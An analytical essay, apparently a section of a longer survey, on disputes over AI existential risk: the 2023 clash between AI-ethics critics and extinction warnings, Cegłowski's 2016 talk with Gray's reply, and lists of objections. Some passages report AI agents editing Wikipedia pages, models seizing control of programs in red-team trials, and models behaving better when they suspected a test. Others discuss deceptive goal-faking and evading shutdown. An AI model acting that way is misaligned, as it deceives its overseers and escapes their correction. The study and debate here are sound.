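Grants and laws are better evidence than ratings, though they are harder to interpret because nobody knows what would have happened without the warnings. Concern about extinction rose sharply in the spring of 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed public statements about it. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years. In November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present effects. Funders might have given more without the warnings, but these figures show that funding did not disappear.

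Governments responded differently. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models. At the AI safety summit that the British government held days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects linked to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The British government said that other international processes and national laws were better suited to those problems. The summit supports the critics' charge better than the executive order does, although a meeting takes up little of a country's capacity to make laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, with strict requirements for high-risk uses of AI.

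President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its parts on discrimination and on powerful models. In that case, a government that wanted less regulation dropped both, so the two concerns were not competing for a fixed amount of it.

Some critics now make a more limited complaint. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions, says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence receives while highly capable existing models already need governing. Nobody can judge whether that attention is out of proportion without some view of how large each danger is.

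### The dispute of 2023

In March 2023 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited research on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, but the four promptly disowned the letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that fearmongering about imagined "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these proposals. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they said that the harms of AI result from what people and corporations do, and that regulators should focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

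Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google, told Reuters that the letter's priorities would benefit the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna answered it in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They also described how companies benefit. In the summer of 2023,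 executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments to curb the most significant risks of AI. Hanna and Bender called the commitments toothless and thought they hinted at an apocalypse instead of addressing what the companies' products were already doing.

Companies may well prefer talk of a distant danger to a lawsuit over wages. But to show that companies gained from talk of extinction, critics would need evidence that it led to weaker rules, and Hanna and Bender offer the meeting more as an illustration than as proof. The industry was also divided. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out more immediate challenges. A company that releases powerful models has as much reason to call extinction a distraction as another has to emphasize it. Bostrom also made his argument years before any of these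 products existed.

Hanna and Bender considered rogue machines a fantasy partly because they thought language models could not reason. They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give stock answers to any question. That comparison is hard to defend after the proofs of 2026. But their list of present harms does not depend on it, and a more capable model could make surveillance or fraud worse.

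The editors of Nature joined the dispute in June 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply published the next year, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that serious discussion of actual risks is. The editors assume that extinction is not an actual risk, which is what Bostrom and his critics disagree about. Time spent on a negligible danger is wasted even if it takes nothing from anyone else, but if AI has a few per cent chance of killing everyone, diverting some effort from present harms might be justified.

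### Whether the same work can address both

Defenders pointed out that the authors had not ignored present harms. Russell has a chapter on the misuse of AI, and Ord mentions discrimination, unemployment and surveillance and says that each could fill a book. This shows that they were not indifferent to such harms, but it doesn't answer Crawford's concern about what the public and funders would take from such books, since few readers will remember *The Precipice* for its remarks on discrimination.

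A better reply is that some work addresses both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Baum (2016), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, answered Crawford in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that October. He compared a drone meant to kill terrorists that also kills civilians with a superintelligence meant to trade shares that attacks people. In both cases, engineers have to stop a machine from doing damage while it pursues some other goal. He also wanted governments to hire people who understand AI, since any AI policy would need them.

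One of Crawford and Calo's own examples supports Russell's warning about incomplete objectives. Researchers trained a system on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the records seldom listed them among those who had needed further care. The system fit the records without capturing what the doctors cared about, and Russell describes the same fault in a far more powerful machine.

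In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) argued that the important division is between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who care how it affects society. He noted that both factions appeal to equality: Crawford's near-term side holds that people count equally whatever their race, and Bostrom's long-term side holds that they count equally whatever century they live in. Baum advised starting with present problems, because AI researchers and politicians are more willing to discuss them and habits of caution might last until the larger dangers arrive. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) agreed that policies and collaborations formed now could affect the long term. They added that people working on immediate problems could use the long-term side's forecasts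 and contingency planning.

Russell's central fear is a machine that fails to do what its owner wants. The Chicago police tool, however, may have done roughly what the police wanted, and the people it singled out were the ones harmed. Better methods of aligning machines with their owners would not have helped those people, and might have made the tool more effective against them. Crawford and Calo therefore asked whether anyone should build certain systems at all, a question that research on side effects does not address.

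Leslie's remedy overlaps with the books' concerns more than he suggested. If a superintelligence would be too capable to restrain once it existed, the time to restrain its makers is while they are building it. A regulator that could inspect a company's hiring software and order changes would also be better placed to inspect the company's most powerful model.

### Where the remedies conflict

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the political version of the charge more precise in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades as people found uses for it. In their view, AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so institutions have many chances to intervene. They argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty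 of controlling superintelligence would make matters worse.

Their main example is nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few companies. This might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also increase those companies' power. Encouraging open-source AI, which anyone can copy and alter, would do the reverse. This trade-off would exist even if everyone had unlimited attention for both dangers, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments cannot address it.

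Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the policy that suits normal technology, partly because they consider catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove the uncertainty.

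The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. On one site, a quarter of them put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. The group added that many of the social harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's own list, such as a loss of trust, are speculative by their definition. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede that even near-term harms are hard to predict. They write that most observers did not foresee the harm that flattering chatbots would do to some users' mental health, and that the election manipulation many people expected has not materialised.

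The two sides disagree about policy, but less than it first appears. The AI Futures Project denies wanting to ban open-source AI while leaving companies alone. Both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A legal scholar writes in Jotwell that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even the measures both sides favour to be very hard to put into practice.

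## Maciej Cegłowski's 2016 talk and the reply to it

On 29 October 2016 Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who runs the bookmarking service Pinboard, told a conference in Zagreb that clever people are especially bad at resisting the idea of superintelligence. His 45-minute talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, brought together many objections that other critics had made separately, and much of it is comedy.

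In January 2017 MIRI published a reply by Matthew Gray, *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, which goes through twenty-two of his arguments in turn.

### The atomic test and the six premises

Cegłowski began with a worry that physicists had in 1945, before they tested the first atomic bomb. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough fuse into magnesium and an alpha particle, releasing energy:

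N14 + N14 → Mg24 + α + 17.7 MeV

If each fusion had set off more of them, the test might have burned the whole atmosphere. The physicists did the calculation, found a satisfactory margin of safety and went ahead. Cegłowski said they could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. He treated the intelligence explosion as another fear of a runaway reaction, and set out six premises behind it:

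1. Thinking minds exist.
2. A brain is an ordinary, though very complicated, arrangement of matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and some may be far more intelligent than people.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics.
6. Whatever its goals, it would want to improve itself.

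Cegłowski thought most people would easily accept that brains are ordinary matter. In a 2026 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one religious reader did not accept this, saying that matter cannot reproduce a soul. The reader still allowed that a superintelligence without a soul might threaten people with extinction, as a natural disaster might.

Cegłowski used the example of a cheetah to support the third premise. Someone who saw one before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution had to produce people before anyone could build one. Likewise, engineers may be able to build kinds of minds that evolution cannot produce.

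Cegłowski illustrated where the premises lead with a story about engineers who build a robot to tell jokes. The robot helps them redesign it, and one weekend, while they are at home, it keeps redesigning itself. On Monday it greets them with a joke so funny that they die laughing, as does everyone else who talks to it. Its only goal is to be funny, so it doesn't care whether people live or die, and it sets off across the galaxy to find other species to amuse. Cegłowski admitted that the story was a caricature and said he meant it as a vaccination. The story makes the paperclip maximiser look silly but doesn't identify a false step in the reasoning.

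Gray thought Cegłowski had laid out Bostrom's argument well, apart from some minor points. Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself. Cegłowski's list of premises also omits the orthogonality thesis and the claim that intelligence brings power over people. He disputed both later in the talk, and his best-known objection, about a cat, is to the claim about power.

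### Cats, emus and an idle roommate

Cegłowski judged the idea both by its own arguments (the inside view) and by how similar claims and groups have usually turned out (the outside view). He found the arguments "somewhat silly, and full of unwarranted assumptions".

Cegłowski started with the definition of intelligence. Like Davis, he doubted that it is a quantity that can keep increasing. He added that the human level might be a compromise, so that a much cleverer being would sink into despair or spend all its time in contemplation. Gray replied that the argument still holds without the word "intelligence", since people build submarines and particle accelerators with brains that evolved for neither. This is a good reason to believe in general ability. It doesn't rule out a compromise, but Cegłowski offered no evidence for one.

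Cegłowski used animals to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control. Stephen Hawking, he said, could not get his cat into a carrier if it refused to go, however much he knew about cats. An AI on a server would be in the same position, since it would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. Einstein, whom Cegłowski described as burly, could try force, but then his intelligence would not help him and the cat might do well. Cegłowski's example of a group failing was the Australian army, which set out in the 1930s to massacre emus with machine guns to help struggling farmers. The emus scattered and survived.

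Gray's most successful reply is to the example of Hawking's cat. A machine with the goal of getting a cat into a carrier can hire someone online to do it. With an internet connection it can also trade shares, rent computers, employ freelancers and make telephone calls. People are easier to influence than cats because they respond to arguments, wages and blackmail, and a machine needs only words to use these. Even if a cat can't be persuaded, intelligence helps a great deal in planning how to move it. Readers on Hacker News added that cat owners do get their cats into carriers, and that zookeepers do the same with tigers by feeding them inside the box for months and shutting the door on the day they have to travel.

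Software on a server can also affect more outside that server than Cegłowski supposed. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, describes evidence that AI agents edited test pages on Wikipedia and tried to relay content through other people's online tools, probably while training for research tasks.

The emus are a better example for Cegłowski. Gray argued that repeated encounters favour the cleverer side, since people once fought rats with clubs and now use traps, poison and birth control. But people could lose to rats for thousands of years and keep trying. A machine whose first attempt failed might not get another, because people also learn from encounters and could switch it off. Gray's argument therefore works best for a machine that can fail without anyone noticing.

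Cegłowski thought that complex minds probably have complex motives. He expected a paperclip maximiser to write poems about paperclips or argue about them on the internet. He said the smartest person he had ever met was a roommate who lay around smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. He saw no reason to assume that a very intelligent machine would want to improve itself, let alone conquer the galaxy.

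Gray answered with the orthogonality thesis, adding that a company can have a complex organisation and still pursue one simple aim, such as maximising value for its owners. His reply to the roommate example dealt more with what is likely. He argued that companies can profit from systems that solve many problems quickly, but not from one that only plays World of Warcraft, and that maximisation is easier to specify than laziness. Gray would have welcomed an unambitious machine and took the roommate as a sign that engineers might be able to build one, but he denied that they would get one by default.

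Cegłowski gave two more reasons to doubt that an AI would improve itself quickly. Nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat this until they are the best neurosurgeon who ever lived, and he thought artificial minds might be as interconnected as brains. He also argued that because more intelligent animals have longer childhoods, people might have to look after a young AI for decades. Gray replied that a program that discovers a faster way to do its calculations can install the change and restart, or make an improved copy of itself.

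Machines can also gain experience from many places at once. Gray imagined a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years, or 100,000 visits in all. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine that learned from a year of its data would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience. The arithmetic is sound, but a record contains much less than the visit it describes, and the pneumonia system that advised doctors to send asthma patients home had also learned from hospital records.

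The last of the inside arguments comes from *Gilligan's Island*, a television comedy about castaways. One of them is a brilliant professor who makes a radio out of coconuts, yet they never manage to build a boat. Cegłowski said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making chips again, a point about culture that Chollet also made. Gray pictured a server farm as whole villages of Einsteins sharing what they learned. That would make up for the castaways' lack of colleagues but not their lack of mines, factories and suppliers. A machine would have to get those from people, and the argument about the cat also concerned whether it could.

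### Where Gray gave way

Gray conceded more to the argument Cegłowski called Slavic pessimism than to any of his others. Cegłowski said "We can't even build a secure webcam," so he doubted that anyone could, on the first attempt, give a machine values that would survive thousands of rounds of self-improvement. He cited Ethereum, a project to turn contracts into code, where someone had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars. He also read out Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and told his audience to write the code for it.

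Gray agreed that this was a good reason not to try. He wrote that a sensible research plan should avoid any need to "solve ethics" or get everything right the first time. It should aim for machines that carry out limited tasks, disturb little else and let people correct them.

The concession did little to weaken his case, because the webcam example only casts doubt on one remedy for the danger. If engineers cannot build a secure webcam, they are unlikely to build a safe superintelligence, which is a reason to worry more about one. MIRI has since become more pessimistic too, stating in *The Problem* that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments intervene to halt development.

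### The visitors in robes

To illustrate the outside view, Cegłowski imagined visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, you can't find a flaw in their argument, but they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and all your experience suggests that they belong to a cult. He thought people who worried about AI had much in common with these visitors.

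Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. In his account, believers imagine an all-knowing, all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or the Devil, and they say that everyone must act now and that they need money. He counted four routes to immortality in their beliefs: medicine, brain scans, reconstruction of the dead from other people's memories and, if the universe is a simulation, a backup copy. He said a committed atheist could enjoy the comforts of faith this way, because engineers would build the god.

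Lanier and Pacific Standard's critic had drawn similar comparisons, and journalists still use religious language. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god". The likeness is real, but it matters only if it explains why people hold the belief. Any claim about an enormously powerful technology will sound a little religious, since people have always attributed such power to gods. Gray's example was medicine, which promises to heal the sick, as religion does. One has to look at the arguments and the results to learn which of them can.

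The comparison with religion also fits hopes about superintelligence better than fears. People who want to live forever have a motive to believe in a kind superintelligence, so it is fair to suspect wishful thinking. Expecting a machine to kill everyone offers no such comfort, although many religions have frightened their followers too. Gray pointed out that a person can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Someone can worry about AI and still think that settling the galaxy would be a waste of effort.

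The novelist Cory Doctorow, who recommended the talk on Boing Boing in 2016, added a political argument to the religious reading. He thought the very rich used the story of AI to present the gap between themselves and everyone else as natural, inevitable and ultimately beneficial. Cegłowski had a similar complaint about the huge numbers of future lives in Bostrom's book, which reminded him of communism as well as Pascal's mugging. Under communism, he said, everything was broken and people lacked basic comforts because it was vital to fix the world first. He saw the technology industry doing nothing for poor people in California and feared that superintelligence would give it the same excuse.

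Cegłowski also thought the belief in superintelligence made people behave badly. Bostrom lists six abilities a machine would need to take over the world: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Cegłowski said believers in Silicon Valley seemed to be working through the list themselves, and called this "AI cosplay". His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. By Cegłowski's account, Altman had assigned teams to reinvent cities and was working behind the scenes to swing that year's election.

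Gray replied that nobody should set the budget for nuclear security by how much they admired Leo Szilard's temperament. That is correct if the question is whether the danger exists, but Cegłowski was asking what believing in it does to people. His concern matters even if Bostrom is right. If people who fear superintelligence decide to build it before someone worse does, their fear brings the danger closer. A reader on Hacker News made this complaint in 2026 about people who warn that AI is coming while trying to accelerate it.

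Near the end, Cegłowski quoted a warning, which he attributed to John Rich, that many people will die of cholera if everybody "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains". The drains stood for surveillance, exploitation and carelessly designed automated systems. He said that ignoring these problems to focus on superintelligence was as if the bomb's makers had worried only about igniting the atmosphere and forgotten that they were building nuclear weapons. Gray doubted that concern about superintelligence would distract people from present problems, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments later gave his view some support. The history of the bomb also fits Cegłowski's argument poorly, because the physicists at Los Alamos both checked the risk to the atmosphere and built the weapon.

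### When one may dismiss an argument one cannot refute

Cegłowski knew he was easily persuaded. In his twenties he often drove home at night through the forests of Vermont, listening to a radio show about conspiracies and fringe theories. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. The arguments about AI gave him the same feeling. He thought someone in this state could reasonably reject an argument without finding its flaw, an idea he took from Scott Alexander.

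In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), which he later reposted on Slate Star Codex, Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. Some were almost as persuasive, but their theories could not all be true, since they variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit or a lost Ice Age civilisation. Alexander concluded that he could not tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors.

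His reasoning follows Bayes' rule, which relates the odds of a claim before and after you hear an argument for it:

new odds = old odds × (chance that the argument would convince you if the claim were true ÷ chance that it would convince you if the claim were false)

Suppose you start by giving a claim a 1 per cent chance of being true, and then an argument convinces you. If false claims convince you as often as true ones, your estimate should stay at 1 per cent. If true claims convince you ten times as often, it should rise to about 9 per cent. How far an argument should move you therefore depends on how well you can tell true claims from false ones in that subject. Alexander ignores only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and otherwise mostly trusts his own reason.

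Many readers of the superintelligence books may be in the position Alexander was in with Velikovsky, finding each side convincing in turn. Anyone who was convinced by Bostrom, then by Chollet, then by Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet has some grounds to distrust their own judgement. But ignoring the arguments only returns them to their initial estimate of the risk, which need not be zero. Someone who began by thinking there was a 1 per cent chance that machines cleverer than people would cause a catastrophe would still think so, and few people would board an aircraft with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. A policy of ignoring persuasive arguments also applies to sceptical talks such as Cegłowski's, whose example of Hawking's cat is funny and memorable but a poor argument.

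Alexander could defer to archaeologists, who agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but AI researchers disagree about superintelligence, so someone who decides to believe the experts still has to choose which ones. Gray could name Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and DeepMind's Shane Legg among the respectable people who took the risk seriously, while other eminent researchers dismissed it. The summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, recorded in October 2025, puts the disagreement among experts about AI's impact at a factor of a thousand.

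Gray accepted that an idea's oddness counts against it at first, but thought it should count for little once you have heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Someone who reasoned from physics and engineering would have had a better chance of winning. Gray also imagined the plant scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Hardly anyone in history could credibly say the same, so on the outside view Borlaug would have been a fantasist. Gray distrusted criticism that works as well against Borlaug as against a real fantasist.

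He picked both examples knowing how they had turned out. Someone who bet against every person who claimed to be able to fly would have won nearly every time. Gray answered that missing a rare exception is acceptable when experiments require few resources, but not when the exception might be the end of humanity. The visitors in robes could say that too. High stakes are a reason to examine an argument more carefully, but they don't make it more likely to be true. Careful examination also requires the ability that Alexander and Cegłowski doubted they had, so Gray's advice to go by the arguments is useful mainly to people who can judge them.

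The outside view has its own difficulty, because someone has to choose what to compare a claim with. Warnings about superintelligence look worthless when compared with cults' predictions that the world would end by a certain date, but much better when compared with scientists' warnings about a weapon they were building, or with what happened to other animals when people arrived. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten calls this sort of dispute "reference class tennis", as when one person compares a country with all countries in history and another compares it with modern countries in the past fifty years. Another commenter notes that people can always find a group, measure or period that fits a conclusion after the fact.

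Cegłowski's own two comparisons support opposite conclusions. His visitors in robes are cranks, but he called the physicists' fear about the atmosphere legitimate. The physicists worked out the answer rather than dismissing the fear because prophecies of doom usually fail.

Cegłowski treated AI differently because nobody understands minds as the physicists understood nuclear reactions. He compared the present study of the mind to alchemy in the seventeenth century. Alchemists were diligent experimenters who rightly believed that matter consists of tiny particles, but their instruments were too imprecise for the discoveries they needed, and they were obsessed with mercury because it was a liquid metal. Such ignorance is no reason to think that something is safe. One Hacker News reader observed that nobody has numbers for AI like those the physicists had for the atmosphere. Cegłowski himself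 pointed out that physicists can now turn other metals into gold, as the alchemists dreamed of doing, and that the same knowledge produced the bomb. At most, his comparison shows that anyone who warned of the bomb in 1650 would have been right but unable to do anything useful about it.

A poor judge of a subject can reasonably dismiss an argument they cannot refute if better judges have examined and rejected it, as they have with Velikovsky's theories. Most people are also poor judges of superintelligence, but the better judges are divided. A reader who cannot assess Bostrom's book can still sensibly refuse to let it persuade them to change careers or give away their savings, but that doesn't mean nobody should study the problem. Alexander saw this limit in his own policy. He thought that people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but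 that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

### Why people still share the talk

Hacker News readers left 580 comments on the talk in December 2016 and another 248 in November 2018. A blogger at Roblog wrote in 2021 of repeatedly digging it out to re-read. In 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, (Roughly) Daily's *If everybody contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains* offered it as helpful context for thinking about AI. In June 2026 it returned to Hacker News, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it again. Someone also posted Gray's reply on Hacker News, and a copy of that listing shows one point and no comments.

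The talk is funny, while Gray's reply is a numbered list. Cegłowski also gave people who know little about AI a way to reject the argument just by remembering the cat or the robes. Some of his remarks about the technology industry have become more persuasive over time. One reader in 2026 quoted the passage about Altman, who became chief executive of OpenAI after the talk, and remarked on how right Cegłowski had been.

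Cegłowski's account of how AI was succeeding has held up well. He said that the breakthroughs came from training relatively simple neural networks on massive amounts of data, that the trained networks were hard to understand, and that this approach gave companies a reason to collect as much data as possible. Language models came from a similar approach. But he inferred that such systems had little room for self-improvement, whereas AI now helps speed up the research that produces its successors. His prediction that an AI would need a long childhood has also held up poorly. A language model learns mostly from text that people have already written, so it does not need years of conversation at human speed.

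Cegłowski compared AI risk to string theory and called it inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". Gray agreed that the difficulty of testing predictions was a huge problem. Boing Boing's 2026 post quotes the line without that qualification, which turns a fair remark about 2016 into a false one about the present. Besides the shutdown experiments, researchers now measure some of the abilities on Bostrom's list, including hacking. Willison quotes a September 2026 report by Anthropic's red team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. In the trials it describes, models tried to seize control of a running program. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 per cent of trials and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 4 per cent, while earlier models such as Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Such trials can show what a model can do to a computer, but not whether it would choose to do it.

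Cegłowski now writes in his CV that he is looking for work on the social and civilisational consequences of AI, with organisations that recognise how transformative it is but are uneasy about "the cramped terms of the current debate". He uses AI in his own programming. He still lists the talk among his highlights and describes it as a critique of "hard takeoff scenarios", though his target in Zagreb was much broader.

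## Published lists of objections and answers

Gray replied to a single critic, but other writers have gathered objections from many critics and answered them one at a time, usually for readers who have already heard some of them. Alan Turing used this form in 1950, when he argued that machines might one day think. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) names all nine objections on Turing's list and partly models his own, much longer list on it.

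Three of the nine objections held that thinking needs something a machine lacks: a soul, consciousness, or a nervous system that works continuously instead of in separate steps. Four were about the limits of machines. Mathematicians had proved that a machine working in separate steps cannot answer some questions, people could name things they thought no machine would ever do, and human conduct seems to follow no complete set of rules. Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Another objection concerned telepathy.

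Only one objection on Turing's list was about danger. He called it "heads in the sand": thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope they are impossible. He thought this too weak to need refuting. He took the objection from telepathy more seriously. He accepted the statistical evidence for telepathy and suggested a telepathy-proof room for his test, a larger concession than most later lists contain.

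### The main lists

The Future of Life Institute wrote its page of myths for the general public and pairs each myth with a fact. It lists as myths both the claim that superintelligence by 2100 is inevitable and the claim that it is impossible.

Scott Alexander wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016 for lay readers, loosely adapting Bostrom's book. He phrases each objection as a newcomer's question and follows each answer with the doubt it is likely to raise. An editor later added notes about newer systems, because Alexander had written that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test.

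Alexander's most original answer takes Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars literally. He supposes that Mars can support ten billion people, and that 100 colonists arrive and double in number every twenty years. He calculates that if they ignore overpopulation until the planet is three-quarters full, they will have had 458 years to prepare and will have only six left. His figures are slightly wrong (they should be about 523 and eight years), but his point holds provided that growth stays exponential. Unlike the colonists, who could count their population, AI researchers in 2016 had no agreed measure of how close they were to superintelligence.

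Russell's chapter on the debate in *Human Compatible* sorts objections by how the objector avoids the problem. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, some people deny that the problem is real. Others accept it but say nobody should try to solve it, or offer a solution that is too simple. In the article he drew from the chapter, Russell also answers the complaint that people who warn about AI ignore its benefits. Mark Zuckerberg had said that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replied that there will be no benefits if people fail to control the risks, and gave nuclear power as an example. Between 1991 and 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much capacity a year as it had just before Chernobyl. Russell's reply is a good answer to the charge of being against AI, but it doesn't show how much delay is worthwhile. Someone who thinks the public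 overreacted to Chernobyl could use the same figures to argue that fear is harmful.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote mainly to change the minds of AI researchers. He sorts about 35 objections into six categories: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. Many of his answers are only two or three sentences long. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) is a longer successor with fuller answers. It groups the objections by the kind of mistake each is supposed to involve.

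Yoshua Bengio's 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, addresses groups of doubters in turn, such as those who think human-level AI is impossible and those who think it will be kind. Yudkowsky and Soares put many of their answers in a chapter-by-chapter online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who read only the printed book therefore see fewer of the opposing views that Publishers Weekly wanted the book to include.

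### Lists by doubters and examiners

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace instead lists gaps in the case for worrying about AI. She divides that case into three claims: that AI systems more capable than any person would probably pursue goals, that those goals would probably be terrible for people, and that such systems could take control of the future. She wrote down the problems that occurred to her and did not try to survey the literature.

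Grace thought "goal-directed" covered very different machines, from a thermostat to a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Companies want machines that can plan, but they may not want the most single-minded ones. If extreme pursuit of a goal is as destructive as Bostrom argued, milder versions should cause enough trouble to put customers off.

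Grace also disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a future shaped by almost-human values could be worthless, for example if a machine's designers forgot to include boredom. She compared learning values to drawing a face. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but a program that has learned from photographs almost never does. A machine that learns values from examples might likewise get them slightly wrong without leaving one out. She made an important exception for a machine that understands its situation and only pretends to share its trainers' goals.

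Other gaps concern power. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann among them, so Grace doubted that a machine somewhat cleverer than a person could outdo a whole society. She also doubted that most goals would make taking over the universe worthwhile. Controlling the universe might help her find romance, she wrote, but it would take an absurd amount of effort. A takeover would be easier for a powerful machine, but Grace thought nobody had shown it would be easy enough to be the machine's best plan.

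After each gap, she describes what the world might look like if that gap matters, so readers can check. In one description, most demand is for systems like GPT that turn an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That fits less well now that AI systems also work as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. In another, systems trained to care about what people care about usually do, "as far as we can tell". Everyday experience with chatbots mostly fits this, but the models that Schoen and colleagues tested behaved better when they suspected a test, so people may not be able to tell what a system cares about from how it behaves.

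Grace's last objection was that the whole argument might prove too much. She rewrote it to be about corporations, which pursue goals that differ from most people's, seek power and can do things no individual can. Few people expect corporations to cause human extinction. A defender can answer that corporations are made of people, who may refuse orders or leave. Grace replied that defenders should then include this point in the argument about AI, and show that nothing similar would restrain machines. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but could not see how anyone would find it overwhelmingly likely.

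Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, took three common arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces and set each out as premises and a conclusion. Most of the seven are philosophers, and one works at the Future of Life Institute. They judged that all three arguments fall short. One is the charge of distraction and another concerns human control, which includes the off switch. They call the third the argument from human frailty:

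1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only if people are careless, ignorant or malicious.
2. So people can reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research groups might each act sensibly and still create a danger together. If a defender of the argument calls the groups' lack of coordination another human failing, then every accident with any technology results from human failings, and the first premise is true but uninformative. Somebody would have to study superintelligence to find out which failings matter for it.

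### "We can just switch it off"

Russell thought that switching the machine off was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, gave a popular version in 2016, asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues note that by 2023 Schmidt saw AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. His 2016 argument holds only if people notice the danger in time and agree to use the switch, and the switch works.

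Turing did not dispute any of this in his 1951 radio talk, though he thought people would feel humbled even if cutting the power worked.

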